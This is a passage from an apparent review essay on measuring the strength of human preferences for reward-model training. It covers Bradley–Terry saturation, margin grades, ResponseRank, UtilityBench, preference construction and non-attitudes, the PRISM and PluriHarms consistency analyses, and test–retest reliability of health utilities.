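Large gaps are hard to measure this way because annotators rarely waver over them. With a gap of 4, the better answer wins with probability 0.982, and with a gap of 8 it wins with probability 0.9997. Twenty annotators would all choose the better answer about 70% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second, so a unanimous vote is weak evidence about which gap is the true one. A developer can work out how many choices are needed from the standard error of the estimated gap, which is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$ for $n$ choices, where $p$ is the probability that the better answer wins.

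| True gap | Chance that the better answer wins | Choices needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.731 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 230 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 12,000 |

Most datasets have only one choice per pair, but the size of the gap between the two answers matters a great deal once a model is trained on the data. In the idealised training described earlier, with $\beta = 1$, a gap of 4 multiplies the odds of the better answer by 55, and a gap of 8 by nearly 3,000.

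Careless answers make the problem worse. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes when the gap is large. On that assumption, the better answer wins 93.4% of the time with a gap of 4, 95.0% with a gap of 8, and never more than 95%. A developer who applied the plain formula without accounting for random answers would never infer a gap above about 2.9, however dangerous the worse answer was.

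More data would not solve Whitfill and Slocum's problem of the spelling slip and the dangerous medical advice, because a win rate depends on how easily people see that one answer is better. Correcting the spelling can even appear to be the larger improvement. Suppose half of the annotators miss a wrong dose and guess. The correct answer then wins 75% of the time, which gives a gap of 1.1. If 99% prefer the text without the spelling slip, the gap for that correction is 4.6.

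### Closer rivals, and more of them

Defenders have good replies to the shortage of choices, and one is to pick better pairs. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers a chatbot that collects new comparisons as it learns. If its answers are always compared with those of the weak original model, they nearly always win, and the results show little about which of them is best. All earlier guarantees for this kind of training therefore needed a number of comparisons that grew exponentially with the range of the scores. Chen and colleagues replace the original model from time to time with a recent version of the chatbot, which keeps the comparisons close. They prove that the number needed then grows only polynomially, and their method also beat the alternatives on every benchmark they tried.

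The same idea helps to measure one large gap. If two answers are 8 points apart, a developer could compare neighbours 2 points apart, but would first have to find three answers in between. By the formula above, about 150 choices at each of the four steps, or 610 in all, would give the same precision as 12,000 direct choices between the original two answers.

Another reply is that one choice per pair is enough if each answer is compared with many others. The basic case in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) is a round-robin tournament, which compares every answer once with every other and scores each by its share of wins. With 100 answers, this takes 4,950 comparisons. Under Bradley–Terry noise, the expected shortfall between the highest-scoring answer and the truly best one tends to zero as the number of answers grows. But preference datasets rarely have close to 100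 answers to one question, so the reward model has to generalise from similar pairs. *ResponseRank* notes that ordinary training relies entirely on this generalisation to estimate strength of preference.

These results show that comparisons can find the best answer, but not that the inferred gaps between answers are the right size. Suppose annotators compare a sound answer about the swollen calf, the same answer with a spelling slip, and a dangerous answer. If 99% prefer the clean answer to the misspelled one, and 99% prefer the misspelled one to the dangerous one, the model places adjacent answers 4.6 points apart. The order is correct, but the spelling slip accounts for half the distance between the clean answer and the dangerous one.

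Part of the problem may be the Bradley–Terry formula. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with a small language model that accurately predicted which of 12 possible outcomes would follow when a simulated robot pushed a cube. A truthful judge then reported which of two candidate outcomes was closer to what had happened, for many such pairs. Training on these comparisons with Bradley–Terry moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that never occurred in any simulated version of the push. Collecting more comparisons didn't help, because an outcome can win many comparisons by being close to the usual result without ever happening itself. When the model was trained on the same comparisons with a different formula, which included the judge's exact rule,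 it put at most 1.4 percentage points on such outcomes.

That experiment concerns probabilities in a single simulated task, but its lesson probably applies to utilities too. Comparisons can yield more information than Bradley–Terry extracts if the developer knows how the judge turns an opinion into a choice. Shi and colleagues knew this because they wrote their judge's rule themselves, but nobody knows the rule that human annotators follow.

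### Grades such as "much better"

A modest way to get more out of each comparison is to ask for a grade with it. For *Llama 2* (2023), a family of language models from Meta, annotators chose among four grades, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". The developers turned each grade into a number $m$, called a margin, and trained the reward model to make this penalty small:

$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B - m)}}$$

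The margin pushes the winner's score further ahead of the loser's when the annotator saw a bigger difference. It made the reward model more accurate on pairs with a clear winner, and a larger margin raised accuracy on those pairs further.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) instead multiplies the ordinary Bradley–Terry penalty by $m$. If an annotator marks one response "much better" ($m = 3$) and the reward model correctly scores it higher, but only by 1 point, the penalty is 2.13 in the margin version and 0.94 in the multiplied version. *HelpSteer2-Preference* argues that such a high penalty for a correct prediction can push training away from that prediction. Multiplying also gives less weight to slight preferences, where annotators make more mistakes.

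Grades can preserve information that plain choices lose. Suppose annotators split evenly between two answers, but those who prefer A call it much better ($m=3$) and those who prefer B call it slightly better ($m=1$). Plain Bradley–Terry gives the two answers equal scores. Multiplying the penalty by $m$ gives A's supporters three quarters of the weight, and A comes out 1.1 points ahead. Grades could therefore help in cases like Halpern and colleagues' example of a misleading win rate.

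However, the annotator chose only "much better", and the developer decided that it should count three times as much as "slightly better". Results in practice have also been modest. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most developers who collect grades reduce them to a winner and a loser before training, and Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the gains were shrinking.

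### ResponseRank: strength from side signals

Other signals cost the annotator no extra effort. People often decide faster when they have a strong preference, and they agree with each other more. Both signals are noisy. Some annotators are slow readers, and long answers take longer for everybody, so a four-second decision may be quick for one person and slow for another. *ResponseRank* deals with this by comparing signals only within similar groups, and by using only their order. With response times it works as follows:

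1. Sort the comparisons into groups in which times mean roughly the same thing, for example one group for each annotator.
2. Within each group, rank the comparisons from the fastest decision to the slowest. Add an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the bottom.
3. Let the reward model predict the gap $s$ between winner and loser in each comparison.
4. Calculate how probable these gaps make the ranking. The chance that a comparison takes first place is its $e^{s}$ divided by the sum of $e^{s}$ over the whole group, including $e^0 = 1$ for the imaginary one. Remove it, do the same for second place, and carry on down the list.
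5. Adjust the reward model to make the rankings as probable as possible.

For example, suppose one annotator made three choices in 1, 2 and 4 seconds. If the reward model predicts gaps of 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5, the observed ranking has a probability of about 16%. If it predicts a gap of 1.07 for all three, the probability is only 9%. Training therefore favours larger gaps for faster decisions. The imaginary comparison has a gap of zero and ranks last, so it keeps the predicted gaps positive. For a group with one real comparison, the probability is $e^{s}/(e^{s}+1)$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula.

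A method can recover the sizes of preferences from rankings alone if it ranks the *differences* between options. Knowing that A beats B and C beats D leaves the sizes open, but knowing that the first difference is bigger than the second restricts them. Under fairly mild assumptions, enough such judgements determine the utilities up to a choice of zero and unit. *ResponseRank* takes this result from work by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet in 1955. It is the best theoretical answer to the claim that annotators must supply numbers.

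The tests are less encouraging about where the signal would come from.

| Strength signal | Where it came from | Result compared with Bradley–Terry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response time | Simulated | Equal performance with 61–83% of the data |
| Response time | Real annotators | Poor |
| Stated strength ("clear" or "slight") | Real annotators | 0.6 points better, not statistically significant |
| Agreement among four annotators | Real annotators | 3.0 points better |
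| Difference in score on control tasks | Simulated | Generally better, often within the margin of error |

The real annotations came from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers judged answers to 5,323 prompts, with four judgements for each comparison. The points are accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of whether a reward model picks the better answer. Response times may have failed because the annotators also had to grade the strength of each preference and justify it, which made the timing noisier. A dataset with a simpler task might give better results, but so far the evidence for using response times in this method comes from simulated people programmed to decide faster when the gap was larger.

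Agreement among annotators did work, and it let the method match Bradley–Terry on RewardBench 2 with about 30% fewer pairs. But agreement is a choice frequency, so measuring it requires several judgements of the same pair. A developer who now pays for one judgement per pair would have to pay for four.

The real-data tests also don't show whether the method recovers how strongly real people prefer one answer to another. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 measures how often the better answer gets the higher score, and a reward model can do well on that measure even if the gaps between its scores are badly wrong. In the simulated tests, *ResponseRank* also measured the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of the gaps, and the method beat Bradley–Terry. Nobody can run the same check on the MultiPref annotators, because their true gaps are unknown.

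### Comparing mistakes across questions

All the comparisons so far are between answers to the same question, and the impossibility theorem covers that kind of data. *UtilityBench* avoids this problem by comparing mistakes on different questions. It uses 18,750 groups of four, drawn from 15,000 questions. In each group, language-model judges picked the most and least harmful mistakes, imagining an ordinary adult who relied on the wrong answer. Two models judged each group, and others joined when those two disagreed.

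The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the choices, which gave each question a score $\eta$ for how serious a mistake would be. They then turned the score into a cost:

$$L = 2\,e^{\eta - \eta_{\text{median}}}$$

The penalties range from 0.07 to 105, where a correct answer is worth 1. They determine how sure a model should be before it answers. A wrong answer has a penalty of $L$ and a needless refusal has a penalty of 2, so answering is worthwhile only if the probability of being right is at least $(L-2)/(L+1)$. For a mistake with a penalty of 10, the threshold is 73%.

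The unit and shape of this cost scale come from the researchers, not from the choices. They set the cost of the median mistake at 2, partly because experiments with money suggest that people feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains. If they had set it at 4, the mistake with a cost of 10 would have a cost of 20, and the threshold would rise to 86%. The choices also fit two different shapes equally well. For three mistakes with scores of 0, 1 and 2 above the median, ordinary reward modelling would treat the scores themselves as utilities, so the two steps would be equal. *UtilityBench* gives these mistakes costs of 2, 5.4 and 14.8, so the second step is 2.7 times the first.

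The researchers also asked 25 master's and doctoral students to make the same kind of choice about 1,500 of the questions. The students' ranking correlated at 0.71 with the models' ranking, and the correlation persisted within groups of similar questions. This is decent evidence that pooled choices can put mistakes in a sensible order, although individual students often disagreed. But a rank correlation can't show whether a mistake scored 100 is fifty times as bad as one scored 2.

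### Forty choices about heart transplants

The most convincing utilities worked out from choices come from *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026), a study of what people think a system for allocating donor hearts should achieve. Each participant compared two imaginary versions of the American system, described by six results: years of life gained per heart, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who get a transplant, the shares among socially disadvantaged patients and among patients who are biologically hard to match, and how far the hearts travel. In one comparison, option B had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list and more years of life per heart than option A, but 55 fewer transplants for people from disadvantaged communities. Participants could also answer "too close to call".

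The method assumes a linear utility. Each result $x_i$, on a scale from 0 to 1 with higher values better, has a weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to 1:

$$u = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_6x_6$$

Every choice then rules out some weights. In a simpler case with only survival and years of life, if someone accepts a loss of 0.3 on years of life for a gain of 0.2 on survival, then $0.2w_s$ must be at least $0.3(1-w_s)$, where $w_s$ is the weight on survival, so $w_s$ is at least 0.6. The next question tests a weight near the middle of the remaining range, perhaps 0.8. The principle is the same with six results, but the calculation is harder, and people needed 40 questions on average (between 17 and 74).

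This method measures the strength of a preference by how much of one thing a person will give up for another, so it avoids the saturation in the table of win rates. A spelling slip would not look as bad as a dangerous dose, because someone could reveal how many slips they would accept to avoid the dose. Unlike Bradley–Terry, the method doesn't need people's answers to vary, and nobody has to answer the same question a hundred times.

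To check the weights, Zilberstein and colleagues gave each participant ten more randomly chosen comparisons. The learned utility matched 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% without the cases that people had called too close. The paper also reports 93.6%, but that figure leaves out the close calls and counts a prediction as correct even when the wrong option has the higher utility by up to 0.1. That allowance is generous, because with the average weights 0.1 is at least a tenth of the distance between the best and worst possible systems. The 80.0% is the fairer figure. It is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but it still means that one clear preference in five went against the person's own fitted utility. The errors could come from inconsistent answers or from the assumption that utility is linear. For the 13 people who wrote explanations, language models that were given those explanations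 did no better than the linear formula, with at most 79.2% accuracy against 82.3%.

The sample was small and not very representative. It had 26 people from academic communities, and the researchers removed those who gave up, typically after about eight questions. The participants also differed a good deal. The average weight on waiting-list survival was 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.20.

Zilberstein and colleagues then used the average weights to train an allocation policy and tested it on records from 2019. The policy achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current policy. Utility was calculated with the same weights, so the test shows that a computer can use such utilities, but not whether the weights are right.

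The method is harder to apply to ordinary chatbot answers. It works because six numbers describe everything the participants had to consider, and the researchers could vary each one. The outcomes of the calf advice could be described in a similar way, by the chance of death, hours in hospital and cost. But two cover letters differ in dozens of ways that nobody has listed, so an annotator can say which is better but has no numbers to adjust. The researchers also prove that without a simplifying assumption such as linearity, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of things that matter.

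## The case that many preferences are made up while the question is being answered

Many psychologists think people often have no settled opinion when a question arrives and form one on the spot from whatever happens to catch their attention. Whitfill and Slocum, who want annotators to state amounts, and their opponents, who want choices, both assume instead that an annotator who has read two answers has a preference to report. If the psychologists are right, developers will still get the numbers or choices they ask for, but those answers might have been different on another day.

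### From empty survey answers to constructed preferences

Doubts that survey answers reflect existing preferences started with political surveys. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) analyzed a panel of Americans who answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their answers correlated only weakly from one interview to the next, and the paper concluded that many of them had no opinion and had answered anyway. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. They are easy to miss, even in a repeated survey. Suppose 40% of people hold a firm view on a yes-or-no question and the rest toss a coin each time. Half of the coin-tossers will give the same answer twice by chance, so 70% of all respondents will appear consistent.

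Converse found that some answers reflected real opinions. Answers to two questions about the treatment of Black Americans were more strongly correlated among the general public (0.57) than among a political elite (0.31), whose opinions on other subjects were far more coherent. He thought this was because most people could see which group stood to gain or lose. *Belief Systems Today*, a review of the research that followed, argues that convictions deserve at least as much study as non-attitudes.

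Economists met the same problem when they asked the public to put a price on cleaner rivers or protected wetlands. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff raised it in the title of a 1991 article, *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* Few people have had to decide what a wetland is worth to them, so an interviewer who asks may be helping to create the value. Fischhoff (2005) linked psychologists' objections to these surveys to much older concerns in their field.

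Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people form their preferences as they decide when a decision is important, complex or unfamiliar, such as choosing a job or an operation. He compares them to a baseball umpire who says of pitches, "they ain't nothing till I call them". His main evidence is that many people choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they turned down. He thinks people build such preferences with shortcuts, such as adjusting a number they have just seen, going by the most prominent feature, or ignoring differences that seem small. An annotator comparing two answers about the swollen calf could go by the warning about clots or by the kinder tone, and might go by a different feature tomorrow.

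Chatbot annotators seem only weakly committed to some of their choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 people chose the better of two answers and then explained why. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected as their choice, and they noticed only 9% of the time. One participant had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected answer, which was muddled and called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

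The page showed only one answer, so people had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked, and some who didn't object still gave reasons that fitted their original choice. The experiment shows that people remember such choices badly, but not that they would choose differently if they saw both answers again.

### Four kinds of response

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to AI training data. They argue that developers should check whether annotators' responses are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They sort responses into four types.

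| Type | What lies behind it | How it shows | What to do with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | No preference; the annotator answers because the task requires it | Scores for the same item change over time | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement built from whatever stands out | Scores change when only the wording changes | Ask more carefully and interpret with caution |
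| Measurement artefact | Confusion, inattention or misuse of the scale | High scores for obvious failures, or answers that depend on the order of the options | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not fully formed | Answers stay stable and fit the person's other views | Train on it |

Another check is whether an annotator answers consistently across different items that involve the same value. None of these checks catches annotators who understand the question differently. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews or statistical comparisons between groups for this problem.

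### Similar questions in PRISM

They tried the checks on two existing datasets, since few others contain similar items scored by the same person. For one of these, PRISM (the forerunner of PRISM-X), 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote their own prompts to chatbots. Kirk and colleagues report that up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two answers at every later turn.

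Ghafouri and colleagues found similar prompts with a small language model that turns each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. They paired prompts from the same annotator if the lists had a similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more. Of 683 pairs, 136 (20%) were inconsistent, yet the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs. They conclude that inconsistency is routine for the typical annotator rather than limited to a few careless ones.

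These two percentages seem to come from different sets of pairs. An appendix describes a much larger set, chosen with the same 0.9 threshold, in which 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) were inconsistent. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), the data contain 42,306 pairs of rival answers to the same opening prompt. That total is so close to 43,933 that the larger set probably consists almost entirely of those pairs. If so, the 56.4% only means that a typical participant scored two *different* answers to one question at least 15 points apart about half the time, as we would expect from someone who preferred one answer to the other.

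Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had identical answers, and in 44 of those the answers also came from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues examined each of these 44 and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at both 87 and 54.

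These people did contradict themselves, but the 44 cases can't show how common that is, because the researchers selected them for their large gaps. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* examines a different set of cases, also 44 by coincidence, in which a participant scored identical answers. These cases weren't selected for large gaps. The median difference between scores was 1 point and the mean was 5.8.

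The two scores may also have been given close together. In PRISM, one model normally answers the same prompt twice only at a later turn, when the participant scores both answers together. In one of the 44 cases, the participant scored two identical replies about investment tips at 100 and 50. The most likely explanation is that both copies appeared on one screen and the participant marked one down to break the tie. Similarly, *Aligning to Illusions* describes an experiment in which people picked the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings almost four times as often as the leftmost, then explained their choice by differences that didn't exist. These preferences are purely constructed, but they reveal little about how stable people's judgements are when the answers differ.

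The four categories also depend heavily on how the researchers read the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of any preference someone might have about them. They put a correct explanation of geocaching rules, scored at 89 and 15, in the same category, although inattention would explain the gap equally well. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

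### Similar requests in PluriHarms

The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Everyone rated every request, so the data are well suited to comparing one person's ratings with each other. Ghafouri and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold to 0.7 and found seven pairs of similar requests, with 673 pairs of ratings. Of these, 240 (36%) differed by at least 15 points, and the median annotator was inconsistent on 36.7%.

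However, Ghafouri and colleagues considered only three of the seven pairs equivalent. In the other four, they expected one request to get a higher harm rating. In one of these pairs, the first request asks how a school records and shares grades, and the second asks what personal details it keeps on its pupils. Rating the second request 20 points higher is counted as inconsistent in the headline figure but as correct in the detailed analysis. About 106 of the 240 inconsistencies are correct judgements of this kind under the appendix's definitions, which are the only ones that fit the totals.

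The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test. In 71% of cases, an annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, and in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. The results varied a good deal by topic:

| Requests | Average ratings | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
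| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

Individual ratings of the app requests often changed a lot, but the changes cancelled out and left the average almost the same. Pooling many annotators would deal with that kind of instability. On the reactor requests, the average fell by 15 points, so the different wording pushed people in the same direction. One annotator went from 100 to 0. However, one version mentions "ignoring alarms" and the other mentions plans to "maximize reactor power output", which sounds more like an ordinary engineering goal. A single researcher decided the two were equivalent, and a reasonable annotator could disagree. A follow-up survey on wording had only 15 participants, too few to settle the question.

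These results support a narrower claim than the paper's headline. Nearly everyone rates plainly harmless requests consistently, but roughly one in five ratings of technical or borderline requests moves by more than 30 points when the wording changes.

### Who goes when inconsistent annotators go

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. This filter uses a different measure, which doesn't involve pairs of similar requests. Language models sorted the requests into themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator and theme, the researchers then calculated

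$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of the same number of their ratings picked at random}}.$$

A low ratio means the annotator gave similar ratings to the requests in a theme. That is a sign of consistency only if the requests deserve similar ratings, and in PluriHarms they often don't. Li and colleagues generated versions of each request ranging from benign to clearly harmful, then picked 150 requests with a wide range of harm levels. Suppose one annotator rates five privacy requests 80, 85, 90, 85 and 80, and another rates them 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95. The variances are 14 and 1,170. If random sets of each person's ratings have a variance of 1,000, the ratios are 0.014 and 1.17. The filter keeps the first annotator and drops the second, who may have noticed that some requests were harmless.

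In the paper's statistical model, differences between themes account for about half of the variation in the ratios, and differences between annotators for about a ninth. The researchers take this as evidence that people's answers are unstable on some subjects, but a wider range of requests within some themes could also explain it.

The 18.6% figure seems to be a mistake. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators at random and recorded the majority verdict on each request, with 50 as the dividing line. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when they drew only from the half of annotators with lower ratios, and on 11 when they drew only from the half with higher ratios. These add up to 28, or 18.7%, which is probably where the published figure comes from, but a developer would apply only one of these filters. Some verdicts would also change by chance, since Li and colleagues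 chose mostly borderline requests, and the researchers don't report how many would change if they dropped a random half of the annotators.

The more "consistent" half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this as a bias towards permissiveness among the inconsistent annotators, but it could equally be a real difference in values, and nothing in the data shows that the stricter half is right. Li and colleagues built the dataset to study this kind of disagreement, which they regard as information about people's values, not noise. A developer who used this filter could remove the more permissive annotators while believing it had removed only careless ones. The less "consistent" half's verdicts also matched the whole group's on 139 of 150 requests, which would be surprising if many of those annotators were guessing.

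Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that many annotation tasks are like this. They also accept that someone who prefers answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that developers can reasonably train on. But they worry that the choices alone can't show whether someone has a weak preference or has none and is guessing. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve a reward model.

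### Preferences that people discover

The economist Charles Plott had good reason to take the psychologists seriously, because he had tried and failed to overturn their best-known result, that people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. Slovic reports that Plott and David Grether drew up thirteen possible objections to the psychologists' experiments. In 1979 they ran their own version, with extra incentives and with economists in charge, and people's choices still contradicted their prices.

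Plott's *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have coherent and stable preferences but need practice to find out what they are. On this view, people make mistakes in unfamiliar tasks, but with enough experience and incentive their choices come to reflect those preferences.

A 1990 experiment by Chu and Chu supports him. The contradictions disappeared in a market where participants repeated the task, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent. An earlier experiment by Knez and Smith counts against him, or at least against the idea that any market removes the contradictions. Their participants could trade the gambles with each other, and many still contradicted themselves.

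Even the favourable result doesn't show that people discovered a preference they already had. Someone who loses money whenever their choices and prices conflict can fix the problem by changing either one. Both Plott and Slovic would expect people to learn to be consistent in the market, so a better test would be to train two groups in different ways and see whether they end up with the same values.

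### What each account predicts for trained annotators

Suppose two groups of annotators are trained to assign amounts of money to medical answers, one with examples of missed emergencies and the other with examples of needless alarm. Both groups then value the same answers about swollen calves. If Plott is right, enough practice and feedback should bring their amounts together and make small changes in wording matter less. If Slovic is right, each group will become consistent, but the first will keep assigning more money than the second to answers that recommend an emergency visit. In either case, a developer who checked only one group would find its annotators reliable.

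Plott's hypothesis also depends on feedback that annotators rarely get. A shopper who buys bad coffee finds out the next morning, but nobody tells the annotator whether the woman had a clot. Annotators more often learn whether they agreed with their colleagues, and the CardinalPrefs bonuses rewarded that agreement. Years of such feedback wouldn't necessarily help annotators discover what they themselves value.

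Slovic's account suggests that developers should accept that they help create the values, and should do so carefully. He and two colleagues compared the designers of environmental surveys to architects who build a value rather than archaeologists who dig one up. They recommended breaking a difficult question into parts and having people weigh the parts against each other before giving an overall value. In the calf example, an annotator might first weigh a small risk of death against an evening in hospital and the cost of the visit. The resulting utilities would partly reflect the developer's choice of parts and examples, so a developer who pooled amounts from groups with different training would mix different scales.

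## Whether the same annotator gives the same utility twice

A developer can test how stable an annotator's utilities are by asking for them again. Health economists have long done this with patients and members of the public. AI researchers have mostly repeated comparisons and short ratings, so the health studies are the closest guide to how consistently annotators would give utilities.

### Two checks and their blind spots

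Test–retest reliability is how closely a person's answers agree when the same question comes up again later. For numbers, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation (ICC). It treats each answer as a steady value plus an error that is new every time:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance of the steady values}}{\text{variance of the steady values} + \text{variance of the errors}}$$

An ICC of 1 means the answers repeat exactly, and an ICC of 0 means all the variation in them is error. For choices, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the share of unchanged choices for chance agreement. If 80% of choices stay the same and 50% would stay the same by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

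The ICC depends on how much the things being valued differ. Suppose a person's errors have a standard deviation of 0.15. If the steady values have a standard deviation of 0.21, the ICC is 0.66. If their standard deviation is only 0.05, the ICC falls to 0.10, although the person's errors are just as large. A high ICC for health states that range from mild tiredness to severe disability is therefore a poor guide to how reliably people can value two decent chatbot answers.

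The interval between the two ratings also matters, because after ten minutes people may remember what they wrote, and after a year they may have changed their minds for good reasons. However long the interval, repeating the question won't reveal an error that the annotator makes both times, such as misunderstanding the scale.

A developer can test an annotator's logical consistency in one session. If one state is worse than another in some respect and better in none, anyone who values it higher has made a mistake, whatever their tastes. A developer could test for this by slipping in the sound answer about the swollen calf and a copy with a wrong dose added. But passing this check proves little, because someone who values everything at 0.7 never puts a worse state higher, and someone who guesses gets a single pair right half the time. The check also doesn't measure the size of the gap, so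 an annotator passes with values of 0.90 and 0.89 as well as with 0.90 and 0.10.

### Asking patients and the public again

Kharroubi, Beyh and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D*, interviewed 126 adults at the American University of Beirut. The SF-6D describes a person's health in six respects, such as pain and vitality. Each participant ranked eight of its health states on cards and then valued them by standard gamble. Three to four weeks later, 21 of them repeated both tasks. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) over the 168 repeated values was 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.75), slightly below the 0.7 that researchers usually want for comparing groups. In the ranking task, all 21 put the same state first both times, the best one, but six changed which of two severe states they put last.

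An ICC of 0.67 sounds respectable, yet individual values moved a lot. The average change was below 0.01, because rises and falls cancelled out. The significance test in the paper implies that the changes had a standard deviation of about 0.22, which corresponds to an error of about 0.15 in each single answer. In the calf example, the value of a wasted evening was 0.90. If an error of that size lowered it to 0.75, the emergency visit would have an expected utility of 0.79, and staying at home would become the better advice at 0.80. (Errors near the top of the scale are probably smaller. Everyone who valued the mildest state in Beirut put it between 0.82 and 0.96.)

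Other retests used different people and methods. Bijlenga, Birnie and colleagues (2011), in *Obstetrical outcome valuations by patients, professionals, and laypersons*, asked 81 Dutch participants to value descriptions of how a complicated pregnancy went for mother and baby. They did this in a group session, and about 70 of them valued a few of the descriptions again at home. Crump, Lau and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents*, surveyed 144 young Americans online, and 103 took the survey again for an extra dollar. Moolla, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*, analysed the answers of 220 Germans who twice completed an online survey that builds each person's utility function step by step. Participants rank nine aspects of health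 and wellbeing, weight them, and rate the levels between best and worst. They then say whether the worst possible state is better or worse than death, and by how much.

| Study | Interval | Task | Agreement between first and second answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kharroubi and colleagues | 3–4 weeks | Standard gamble | ICC 0.67 |
| Bijlenga and colleagues | 3–16 days | Rating scale | ICC 0.69 |
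| | | Time trade-off | ICC 0.46 |
| | | Choice between two descriptions | Kappa 0.25 |
| Crump and colleagues | 1 week | Rating scale | Rank correlation 0.20–0.40 |
| | | Time trade-off | Rank correlation 0.22–0.38 |
| | | Standard gamble | Rank correlation 0.25–0.37 |
| Moolla and colleagues | 2 weeks | Is the worst state better or worse than death? | 83% unchanged, kappa 0.64 |
| | | By how much? | ICC 0.12 |

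The German result is the most worrying for anyone who wants utilities. People mostly kept their view of which was worse, but the size of the difference they gave in one survey was almost unrelated to the size they gave in the next. Changes of mind about death don't explain this, because the ICC was also 0.12 among people who chose the same side both times.

That unstable number affects all of a person's other utilities, because it sets the length of the scale. Suppose someone puts the worst state at 0.4 in the first survey and at −0.2 in the second. A problem that is a tenth of the way from full health to the worst state lowers utility by 0.06 the first time and 0.12 the second, even if the person's view of the problem hasn't changed. Whitfill and Slocum's relative values carry a similar risk, since each annotator valued everything against one reference improvement.

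Inattention probably caused some of the instability in Germany. When the 220 respondents retook the survey two weeks later, 24 reported a different level of education. But Moolla and colleagues had already excluded people who gave more than two illogical answers, so the full sample would probably have been less consistent.

Crump and colleagues measured the adolescents' consistency with Kendall's tau-a, a rank correlation based on pairs of participants. It is the share of pairs in which the same person gave the higher value both times, minus the share in which the order flipped. Without ties, a value of 0.3 means that the order held in 65% of pairs and flipped in 35%. Ties count as neither and pull the result towards zero. The lowest figure, 0.20, is for perfect health on the rating scale, where sensible participants would all give the same top mark, so it may partly reflect agreement among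 participants. But the adolescents clearly struggled, since only 9–50% of rankings, depending on the method, followed the obvious order of the four states from best to worst.

### Are choices steadier than numbers?

If comparisons were much more repeatable than utilities, that would be a strong reason to keep using them, but the clinical evidence is mixed. The Dutch participants called the choices easy and the time trade-off difficult, yet the choices had the lowest reliability. However, each person repeated only a few choices, and kappa isn't directly comparable with an ICC. A choice between two nearly equal descriptions can also flip after a small change of opinion that would barely change a rating.

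*Reconsidering the use of rankings in the valuation of health states*, by contrast, found that rankings were more repeatable than time trade-off values. It calculated an ICC for each of 211 people across the states that person judged twice. The median was 0.93 for rankings and 0.79 for time trade-off values. Converting the time trade-off values to ranks raised their median only to 0.84, so people seem to order states less consistently when they have to trade years of life for them.

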